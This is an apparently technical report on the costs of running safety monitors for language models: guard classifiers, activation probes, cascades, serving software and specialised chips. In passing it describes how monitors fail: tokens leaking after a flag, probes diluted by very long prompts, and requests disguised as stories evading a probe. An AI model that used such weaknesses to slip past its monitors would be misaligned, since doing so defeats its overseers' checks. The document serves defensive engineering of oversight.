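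The delay from output checks is harder to hide than the delay from input checks. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, dealt with this by checking the output as it was generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one guard for the input and another for the output. After each new token, the output guard estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The guard caches its earlier results, so each step processes only one new token.

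In automated tests about chemical weapons, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% inference overhead and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic has since replaced this design with a cascade that needs much less computation.

A guard that checks every token must, like decode, fetch all its weights for each token, unless the operator batches the checks of many users. It could instead wait and process 20 tokens together in almost the same time as one, but up to 20 tokens might then reach the user before the guard has judged them. Sharma and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output guard had flagged a reply.

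### Where to put the guard

The simplest option is to run the guard on its own accelerator. Its checks then share the chip only with each other, and the served model keeps all its memory. At peak rate, an H100 can process about 62,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter guard, or 31 exchanges of 2,000 tokens. At Chen's rental price of $3.50 an hour, each exchange costs about 0.003 cents. If the service handles only one exchange per second, however, the chip is idle 97% of the time and the cost rises to about 0.1 cents. Small services therefore have more reason to share a chip than large ones, which can easily keep a separate guard chip busy.

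An operator can also reserve part of a shared accelerator for the guard model. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a data-centre GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own arithmetic units and memory. This stops the guard and the model it monitors from taking capacity from each other, but also prevents them from using each other's idle capacity. On a quarter of an H100, the 8-billion-parameter guard would take about 65 milliseconds to read 1,000 tokens, compared with 16 on the whole GPU. A 0.3-billion-parameter encoder would take about 2.4 milliseconds on the same quarter, so it is much better suited to a small part of a GPU.

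In theory, the cheapest way to run a guard model is to use the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. In the earlier example of an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B for 295 users, each decode step takes 16.3 milliseconds because of memory traffic but needs only 4.8 milliseconds of arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter guard reading 5,000 tokens from several users needs 81 milliseconds of arithmetic but only one fetch of its weights, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. If the chip spreads the guard's work across seven decode steps, it can finish both jobs in about 119 milliseconds, compared with 195 if it runs the guard after the seven steps. Users' replies would be about 4% slower than with no guard, and the guard's verdicts would take 119 milliseconds instead of the 81 they would take if the guard ran alone.

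This calculation assumes that the two jobs overlap perfectly, which real chips don't achieve. Serving systems commonly combine prefill and decode in one step when both belong to the same model, because the two can then share each fetch of the weights. A separate guard has different weights and can't share them this way, so it must run as a second program that competes for memory bandwidth. The operator could avoid this by using the served model as the guard, with different instructions, but if that model has 70 billion parameters, each checked token would take almost nine times as much arithmetic as with the 8-billion-parameter guard.

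### How sharing delays the slowest checks

Sharing a chip may barely change the average check time but still make a few checks very slow. Suppose a guard shares an H100 with Llama-3.1-8B, and a user submits a document of 100,000 tokens, which takes about three seconds to process even at peak rate. If a check arrives just after the chip has started on the document, it may take three seconds instead of 16 milliseconds. Serving software can split the document into pieces of, say, 2,000 tokens and run guard checks between them, which cuts the wait to less than 0.1 seconds.

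Rare delays matter more for agents than for chat because agent sessions involve more checks. If one check in a hundred is very slow and the delays are independent, a session with 50 checks has about a 40% chance of at least one slow check, compared with 1% for a session with a single check.

In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, Swami (2026) ran the same image classifier on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots and other devices, once on its GPU and once on its main processor. Meanwhile, other programs kept the main processor 75% busy, filled half the memory, used the disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections. 99% of the classifications finished within 10.9 milliseconds on the GPU, compared with 165.1 milliseconds on the main processor. A controller that runs ten cycles per second can allow only 100 milliseconds. The classifications were almost identical, so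 a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the delay.

The two paths also differed in software and numerical precision, with the GPU running NVIDIA's TensorRT with 16-bit numbers and the main processor running ONNX Runtime with 32-bit numbers. Comparing each path's times across loads largely removes this complication. The GPU's average stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds under every load, while the main processor's rose about sevenfold, from 14.5 milliseconds when idle to 104 under the combined load. Swami attributes the difference mainly to the GPU's reserved access to memory.

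None of the competing programs used the GPU, however, so the experiment doesn't show how a guard would perform on a GPU that is also running a served model. The main processor's results are closer to that situation, because there the classifier had to compete for arithmetic units and memory. They apply even more directly to guards such as GuardNet, which run on the server's main processor. This frees the accelerator, but the 50 milliseconds GuardNet takes could become much longer when the main processor is busy with other work.

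## Reading the served model's own activations

A separate guard model, wherever it runs, has to reprocess text that the served model has already processed. An activation probe reuses the served model's own computation, so it adds far less computation than any guard model, provided that the serving software can read the activations without slowing the served model down.

### From activations to a running score

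For each token, every layer of the served model outputs a list of activations as long as the model's width. The simplest probe, a linear probe, has one weight for each number it reads. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, −4 to about 2% and +4 to about 98%.

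A probe can read one layer or several. Cunningham and colleagues joined the outputs of all layers into one long list and gave the probe a weight for every number. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

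The score of a single token is noisy. A harmless chemistry answer may contain one word that scores high, and a monitor that judged each token separately would stop the reply there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score of 16 consecutive tokens. In use, they replaced this average with an exponential moving average:

running score = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous running score

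Here α is a fraction that sets how quickly the running score responds to new tokens. The server has to store only one number per conversation, while an average over 16 tokens would require storing all 16 scores. Suppose α is 0.1 and the running score is −4. One token scoring +6 raises it only to −3. If the tokens after it also score +6, the running score passes zero on the fifth +6 token, counting the first.

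Training such a probe is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it before it ends. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a probability of 50% on that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues made each token's influence on training grow exponentially with its score. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless then hardly count, so it can give the shared opening a low score with little penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which suits a system where one alarm ends the reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

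### A few hundred thousand operations per token

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × layers × width operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations for such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

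These dimensions don't match the published model. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B. (The older Gemma 2 27B had 46 layers.) The correct figure is therefore about 667,000 operations per token, and the guard needs 12,000 times as many, not 21,000. The conclusion hardly changes, since the corrected figure adds only about 0.001% to the 54 billion operations that Gemma 3 27B needs for each token.

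The probe also needs little memory bandwidth. With 16-bit weights it occupies about 0.67 megabytes, which an H100 can fetch in 0.2 microseconds. Fetching the 54 gigabytes of Gemma's weights takes 16 milliseconds, about 80,000 times as long.

The probe itself uses so little computation that faster hardware would barely speed it up. The remaining overhead comes from the guard model, which runs when the probe's result is uncertain, and from the software that gives the probe access to the activations.

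### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe did almost as well on the recorded attacks as a guard model made from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. They therefore used the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where an alarm leads to a closer check and not directly to a refusal. The average cost of checking an exchange in a cascade is

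cost = c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 is the cost of the second, and p is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. It is convenient to set c2 to 1, so that a total of 1 means running the second stage on everything.

Before they used a probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two guard models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The formula gives a total of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second guard on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share the paper reports. A second guard that used less compute would have saved little, because the first one processed all the traffic.

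In the final system, a linear probe replaces the first guard. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the total cost is 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. The paper reports the same eightfold reduction. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the second-stage guard, so a chip that ran it at half the cost would roughly halve the total. A probe that escalated half as often would have the same effect.

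The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It gives each system's computation relative to that of their previous generation of monitors, which they set to 100.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
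| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Both cascades fit the formula. Dividing 27.8 by 0.43 and 3.5 by 0.055 gives about 64 each time, which should be the cost of running the newer second-stage guard on all traffic. The paper credits the newer guard and its software with a threefold reduction, but going from 150 to 64 is a 2.3-fold reduction. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though it hardly affects the comparison between the two cascades.

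The formula uses averages and assumes that escalated exchanges are as long as the others. If they were twice as long, the second stage would need twice as much compute as the 5.5% suggests. The formula also leaves out waiting time. In most exchanges the user never waits for the guard, but in the rest the guard has to process everything that came before. For 20,000 tokens, this takes an 8-billion-parameter guard more than 0.3 seconds on an H100.

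### Live traffic and paid attackers

Cunningham and colleagues measured the escalation and refusal rates of the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores requests but doesn't act on its verdicts.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the guard's, weighting them 55% and 45%. This works well because the two make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's and guard's scores agreed less than the scores of two guard models did, and the probe and guard together stopped more attacks than the two guards together.

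The vulnerability figures in the table come from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system for its developer. Anthropic offered participants up to $35,000 for getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts against the final system. One attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning that it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as thoroughly as an unprotected model would. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that did this for all eight.

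The system that uses the least computation therefore also has the best record, but a single successful attack is weak evidence that it is more secure. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade of two guards. If the final system were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same chance of success, testers would still have about a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system in the table, the chance would be about 12%. The testers' skill and some of the questions also changed between rounds. The results better support the more modest conclusion that replacing the first guard with a probe saved most of the computation without making the system noticeably easier to break.

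### Overhead as a share of total inference

The 3.5% in the table is relative to the cost of older monitors. If those monitors added 23.7% to the cost of running the served model, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did, the final system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The 0.8% figure assumes that the older monitors in the comparison cost the same share as the published ones, although Anthropic rebuilt them for the tests. It also assumes that the served model costs as much per token as the one behind the 23.7% figure. The guard's cost per token is the same whatever model it protects, so the percentage rises when the served model is cheaper. If a served model cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.0, the overhead would be about 5% instead of 1%.

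The parameter-count rule gives a similar result. The 8-billion-parameter guard adds about 11% to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter served model if it reads all the traffic, but only about 0.6% if it reads 5.5% of it. That share depends on the mix of users. A service for chemists would probably escalate far more than 5.5% of its exchanges to a guard that looks for chemical weapons.

### Probes for Gemini

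Google DeepMind has also developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The experiments covered prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the model's replies. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.

These probes read only one layer, from the middle of the model. A small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, transforms each token's activations before the probe scores them. On a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, this would take about 1.1 million operations per token, which is more than an all-layer linear probe needs but thousands of times fewer than a guard needs. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check the same prompts.

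Their cascade also leaves more decisions to the probe. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those above another, and passes only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a guard. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide and overlap. If the probe costs almost nothing, that saving would mean about 2% of prompts go to Flash. For the setting with the fewest errors, the paper reports 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the exact saving is uncertain.

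Long inputs caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into prompts full of program code and built harmless prompts in the same way. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
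| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a prompt of 900,000 tokens fails because a harmful request of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.1% of the prompt and hardly changes the average. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens can raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for most of their experiments. Their probe averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and then takes the highest average.

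They trained this probe only on short prompts. An older type of probe did about as well when they also trained it on long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit into the accelerators' memory. It's unclear from Anthropic's results how well its own probe would do on such long prompts, because Cunningham and colleagues cut off their recorded attacks at 20,000 tokens.

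Kramár and colleagues show that a probe that gives tokens different weights can be updated at each step without going back to the earlier tokens. For a weighted average over the whole text, the server can keep two running totals, one of the weighted scores and one of the weights, and divide the first by the second. A probe with ten such averages needs only about 20 stored numbers per conversation, regardless of its length.

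### What the serving engine must provide

Anthropic and Google control the software that runs their models. Most other operators use a serving engine, a program that handles batching, caching and the division of work among chips, so which activations they can read depends on the engine. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM lets an operator compile the model before serving it, but an operator who does so has to declare the activations as an output before compiling.

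vLLM has offered a built-in way to save activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses software written for speculative decoding. In this technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the served model checks them all in one step, which can make decode two to five times as fast. Some draft models need the served model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to deliver them. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that merely stores the activations in a KV cache of its own, and another component then writes them to disk.

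The built-in feature is poorly suited to a live monitor. It saves activations for the prompt but not for the reply, and its first version held up other work while it wrote to disk. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the feature for training draft models and for analysing a model offline. The feature also takes the place of a real draft model, since vLLM's code treats it as a form of speculative decoding with exactly one proposed token. An operator would presumably have to choose between saving activations this way and using a draft model to speed up decode.

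Batching makes activations harder to access because the engine processes tokens from many users in the same step. *vLLM-Lens* presents a plug-in that looks up where each user's tokens begin and end, so it can apply a probe to one request and not to others in the batch.

Precompiled execution is another obstacle. Researchers usually read activations with hooks, which are pieces of Python code that run when the model reaches a certain layer. An ordinary hook doesn't run when CUDA Graphs replays recorded GPU work, because the replay leaves out the Python code. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a system that Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, built on SGLang to read activations from the large open model Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire left out support for CUDA Graphs because it needed activations only from prefill, where the graphs matter less.

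Giving up the graphs is harder when a monitor runs during decode. It is better to write the probe as a GPU operation and record it in the graphs with the model. The probe then runs at every step for every user in the batch, which is acceptable because it takes little compute.

Large models also need more than one chip. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) points out that existing tools for reading and changing activations support multi-GPU models less well than single-GPU models. The difficulty depends on how the operator splits the model. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a part of every layer, and the chips regularly add up their partial results. After each addition, every chip has the complete activations. Goodfire reads them at this point in a model that runs on eight GPUs, and the plug-in described in *vLLM-Lens* needs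 to read them on only one of the chips.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, so no single chip has all the activations that an all-layer probe needs. But a linear probe's score is a sum over layers, so each chip can calculate its own layers' part and pass the running total to the next chip with the activations it already sends. This adds only one number per token to each transfer.

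Speculative decoding and caching can both corrupt the running score. If a draft model proposes five tokens and the served model accepts three, the served model has still computed activations for all five. The probe must leave out the last two, or text that never became part of the reply could trigger an alarm. When a prompt is cached, the engine skips the tokens it has already processed, so the probe receives no activations for them. The server can avoid this gap by storing the running score with the KV cache and resuming from that score.

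### Exporting activations or scoring them in place

Research tools typically copy activations off the accelerator for later analysis. Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which comes to about 377 kilobytes per token with 16-bit numbers. A server that processes 10,000 tokens per second would have to export 3.8 gigabytes per second. With the real dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, the rate would be 6.7 gigabytes per second, or about 580 terabytes a day if the operator kept everything. If the accelerator calculates the score itself, it has to export only 4 bytes per token, or 40 kilobytes per second.

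When training their probes, Cunningham and colleagues recomputed activations from all layers because they found that moving the activations to main memory or storage took far longer. Kramár and colleagues needed activations from only one layer and found it faster to save them to disk.

Exporting activations can slow the served model. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test in which OPT-30B, an older open model, completed 1,000 prompts while the plug-in exported one layer's activations for every token. With the plug-in, the model ran about 20% slower than on plain vLLM but eight times as fast as on Hugging Face's Transformers, a library that many researchers use to read activations.

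A tool called DMI-Lib reduces the slowdown by exporting activations in the background. It places them in a buffer that spans GPU memory and main memory, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for the export (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). The overhead was between 0.4% and 6.8% when the server worked through a batch of stored requests, and 6% on average under moderate live traffic. The tool's developers also report, in ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, that the tool covers both prefill and decode, and that in one setup it captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in feature.

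These slowdowns can cancel the advantage of a probe. In the example with a 70-billion-parameter served model, a cascade with a probe cuts the guard's overhead from 11% to 0.6%. But if the export slows the served model by 20%, the total is about 21%, and the operator would do better without the probe. With a 6% slowdown, the total is 6.6%. The comparison is rough, because it adds running time to computation and the tests used different models, but it shows why a live monitor should calculate its score on the accelerator.

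Cunningham and colleagues count their probe's operations but don't report how much it slows the served model. The slowdown should be tiny if the probe runs as part of the recorded GPU work. A careless implementation could slow the model more than the operation count suggests. For example, if the server's main processor had to start a separate GPU program for each of Gemma's 62 layers, every token would require 62 additional starts, and the GPU might have to wait for each one.

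### One probe for one model

A guard model reads text, so an operator can use the same guard for several served models. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because another model's activations have different meanings. Even a new version of the same model needs a new probe. Training a probe takes little data. Kramár and colleagues used about 3,200 prompts, and Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of the data they had prepared for their guards. Testing takes much more work, since 1,700 hours of red-teaming on one version don't guarantee the same result on the next. An operator who stores the served model's weights with fewer bits should also retest the probe, because this changes the activations slightly.

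A probe also requires access to the model's weights, or at least to a server that runs them. A company that rents a model through another company's online service sees only the text. It can put its own guard in front of the service, but it can use a probe only if the provider offers one.

It is unclear whether probes are harder to fool than guards. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The results for Gemini are mixed. On known jailbreaks, the probe with ten-token windows missed 2.4% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But when Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

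The second stage of a cascade can't correct such a miss, because the guard never reads a request that the probe has cleared. The operator can lower the probe's threshold so it clears fewer requests, but the guard then has more to read. If the escalation rate rises from 5.5% to 11%, the cost of the cascade doubles. Cheaper hardware for the guard would help even though the total overhead is already small. If a new chip halved the guard's cost, the operator could escalate twice as many requests for the same money.

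## Dedicated chips for guard models

A probe has to run where the served model's activations are. A guard model needs only the text, so an operator can move it to a different chip. The time until the verdict is then roughly

time = network trip + queue + reading + (tokens written × time per token)

A guard model's check spends almost no time on the network if it runs on the served model's own accelerator, but it may have to wait in a long queue. In the earlier example, a check that arrived just behind a 100,000-token document could wait three seconds. On a separate chip, checks wait only behind other checks, but each one has to be sent over the network.

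The user may not notice that trip if the served model is still processing the question, which took 35 milliseconds in the earlier example with four H100s. A verdict that takes 200 milliseconds would delay the first word by 165 milliseconds.

### Weights in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras make accelerators that keep a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) gives the chip's size as 57 times that of an H100 and its memory as 44 gigabytes, which is easily enough for an 8-billion-parameter guard with 16-bit weights. An H100-sized chip with the same memory density would hold less than 0.8 gigabytes, so a company that uses ordinary-sized chips, as Groq does, has to spread even a modest guard over many of them. At that density, a guard with 20 billion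 4-bit weights would need 13 chips.

Once the weights are on the chip, fetching them takes little time. Much of the remaining delay probably comes from passing results from one layer to the next and, where the model occupies several chips, from one chip to another. But fetching the weights still takes a lot of energy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* that reading a weight from SRAM typically takes several times as much energy as computing with it.

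Independent tests have confirmed that Cerebras's chips are fast. The company advertised 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, and Willison got 1,833 from its public demo. That is almost nine times the 208 tokens per second that an H100's memory bandwidth allows for one user. Liu and colleagues measured 2,940 tokens per second on Cerebras's public service with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI that uses only a few of its experts for each token. Neither model is a guard, but retraining a model as a guard doesn't change the amount of computation each token takes.

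Groq runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model that reads a policy written by the operator, reasons about whether a text violates it, and gives a verdict. In *Day Zero Support for OpenAI Open Safety Model*, Groq reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second. Vercel, which forwards developers' requests to model providers, publishes median times from live traffic in *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B*. The first token arrived after 0.2 seconds from Groq and 0.5 seconds from the other provider listed, apparently Amazon Bedrock. The other provider then generated 115 tokens per second. Vercel gives no generation speed for Groq, so the figure of 1,000 comes only from Groq.

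According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), NVIDIA agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's designs, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and presented a chip based on them in March 2026.

### General accelerators reserved for guards

An operator can also set aside ordinary accelerators for guards. In April 2026, the security company Netskope announced that its guard software would run on Google's TPUs, inside each customer's Google Cloud account. The software checks prompts, replies, and the data that passes between an agent and its tools.

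A TPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory, as a GPU does, so the same limits apply. Most of the benefit is that the guard doesn't compete with the served model for capacity and the text stays within the customer's account. Netskope promises "very low latency" but gives no times, model size or error rates, so its announcement doesn't show how much the TPUs help.

OpenAI has published much more about Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models. OpenAI could reserve some of these chips for guard models, although Jalapeño isn't a dedicated guard chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that software can explicitly place the KV cache and other data and keep them local, so processing units spend less time waiting. Running GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño generated up to 1,459 tokens per second for one user, compared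 with 535 on NVIDIA's GB200. For requests of about 8,000 tokens with replies of about 1,000, its shortest total time was 1.03 seconds, compared with 1.80 on the GB200. At peak throughput, Jalapeño processed about 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt of rated power, and this efficiency matters more than speed for checks that nobody is waiting for.

OpenAI reports no test of Jalapeño with a guard model, but gpt-oss-safeguard also comes in a 120-billion-parameter version, which should run about as fast as the GPT-OSS model of that size. A 300-token explanation would then take about 0.2 seconds on Jalapeño and 0.56 seconds on the GB200. OpenAI would presumably also use Jalapeño for the models it serves to users, so the guard's share of the total wait might not fall.

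OpenAI took these measurements of its own chip, though it used a public benchmark. The analysts who maintain that benchmark have also tested the chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI invited them to its labs to do so. Their test is stronger evidence than the company's measurements alone, but nobody can yet repeat it on a rented chip. OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026.

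### Weights fixed in the circuit

The Toronto startup Taalas builds the weights of one model into the chip itself. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy the company. According to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about Taalas, the weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory written during manufacturing, while a smaller amount of SRAM holds the KV cache and some adjustable weights. Taalas chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and carry out the multiplication. The chip therefore never has to fetch the fixed weights, and its speed depends on how fast signals pass through the layers and how fast it reads the KV cache.

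The first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user, and Taalas has claimed 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200 at a tenth of the power. The company measured its chip in its own labs and took most of its competitors' figures from NVIDIA and Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the public demo so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot. The chip is evidently very fast, but *Hardwired* noted about three weeks after the launch that nobody had published independent tests.

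The factor of 73 applies to a single user. In the earlier example, an H100 running the same model for 295 users produces at most about 18,000 tokens per second in total. If HC1 handles one user at a time, its total output is about the same. Its clear advantage is that nobody has to wait for a large batch, which matters for a blocking check but not for a review after the session has ended.

HC1 stores the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic concedes reduces quality. This could change a guard model's verdicts when its scores are close to the threshold. The chip's next generation will use 4-bit numbers in a standard format.

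HC1 also has little room for a KV cache. In the chip that Liu and colleagues designed, 320 megabytes of SRAM take up 136 square millimetres. At that density, all 815 square millimetres of HC1 would hold less than 2 gigabytes, enough for about 15,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's cache at 16-bit precision. The weights need much of the chip's area, so the real limit must be lower. The cache could hold chat messages but not a 50,000-token agent transcript.

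### One-word verdicts and written reasoning

Fast decoding saves a lot of time when a guard model writes an explanation, but almost none when it answers in one word. The table shows how long an 8-billion-parameter model takes to generate 100 tokens for one user, excluding the time to process the input.

| Chip | Tokens per second | Time for 100 tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 62 | 1,600 ms | Chen's test with plain PyTorch |
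| H100 | 208 | 480 ms | limit set by memory bandwidth |
| Cerebras | 1,833 | 55 ms | Willison's use of the public demo |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 6 ms | Taalas's own labs |

An H100 needs 16 milliseconds to read 1,000 tokens, so no chip can save more than that for a guard that answers in one word, and the network trip can easily take that long. If the guard writes a 100-token rationale, Cerebras saves more than 400 milliseconds even compared with an H100 at its limit.

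HC1 would also avoid the tradeoff between chip time and waiting time that batching creates. Each rationale would take about 6 milliseconds of chip time, slightly less than on an H100 with a large batch, and the wait would also be about 6 milliseconds.

The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b show a similar pattern. Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* gives an example policy that prohibits attempts to override a model's instructions. The guard writes out its reasoning, then returns an answer of roughly 50 tokens, made up of a verdict, a category ("Direct Override") and a one-sentence rationale. Suppose the reasoning and answer total 300 tokens per check, and an agent session contains 50 tool calls that each need a check.

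| Guard | Time per check | Time for 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Groq, 300 tokens | 0.5 s | 25 s |
| Same guard at the other provider, 300 tokens | 3.1 s | 155 s |
| Same guard on Groq, if it wrote one token | 0.2 s | 10 s |
| Same guard at the other provider, if it wrote one token | 0.5 s | 25 s |
| 8-billion-parameter guard on a nearby H100, one token | 0.016 s | 0.8 s |

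The calculation uses Groq's own speed figure and Vercel's figures for time to first token. Groq saves more than two minutes per session if the guard reasons, and 15 seconds if it answers in one word. The network and the providers' queues may account for much of those 15 seconds. An ordinary GPU close to the served model is faster than either.

Paying for fast decoding makes sense only if the reasoning improves the verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. On ToxicChat, a set of real chat messages, the 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 79.9 and the 120-billion version 79.3, so the larger guard didn't help there. The reasoning guard's practical advantage is that an operator can change the rules by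 editing the policy, without training anything. Reasoning may also matter more for agents, as Anthropic's auto mode suggests.

### What a separate chip costs

Besides adding a network trip, a separate chip needs its own copy of the conversation and its own KV cache. On Cerebras's chip, an 8-billion-parameter guard leaves about 28 gigabytes for caches, enough for roughly 210,000 tokens, or four agent sessions of 50,000 tokens each. A fifth session would have to wait or push out another session's cache, which the chip would later have to rebuild. If the chip belongs to another company, users' conversations also end up on that company's machines, which Netskope's arrangement avoids.

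A reserved chip also costs money when traffic is low. If an operator buys enough chips for the busiest hour and average traffic is 40% of that peak, each check costs 2.5 times as much as on a fully loaded chip. At night, the operator could use idle TPUs or GPUs to review finished sessions or retrain the guard, but a chip with fixed weights can only run its one model.

Small services can avoid idle capacity by paying per token. Groq charges $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 costs about 0.017 cents, and less if the policy is already in Groq's cache. Renting an H100 at $3.50 an hour is cheaper only above about six such checks per second, if the H100 can handle that many.

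Cascades make it harder to keep a dedicated chip busy. If a probe passes only 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, a service needs about 560 exchanges per second to fully use one H100 that can check 31 per second. Few services are that large, so a good probe removes much of the reason to buy dedicated hardware for the guard.

The probe has to stay with the served model, but its score is only a few bytes. So a system that combines the probe's score with the guard's, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, could run the probe and the guard on different chips.

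### Updating a guard fixed in silicon

Operators retrain their guards when people find new ways around them, and on a GPU this can be quick. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that identifies unfamiliar prompts and learns from the jailbreaks among them. Its initial training took 1.5 hours on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming.

Changing the fixed weights requires a new chip. Bajic says that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months, and SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change. But SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. If so, manufacturing adds to the delay. Willison also infers from the company's plans that its lead times are fairly long. Even with a two-month wait, a jailbreak that spreads online would keep working against the old weights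 until the new chips arrived.

Liu and colleagues designed a chip that exists only as a layout and a simulation. They estimate that the first chip for an 8-billion-parameter model would cost $38 million. For GPT-OSS 120B, which needs 16 chips, new weights would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for photomasks, the templates that a factory uses to print circuits. The masks would cost about $2.3 million per chip, and an 8-billion-parameter guard would need one or two chips. Taalas may pay less, since it changes fewer layers and uses an older manufacturing process.

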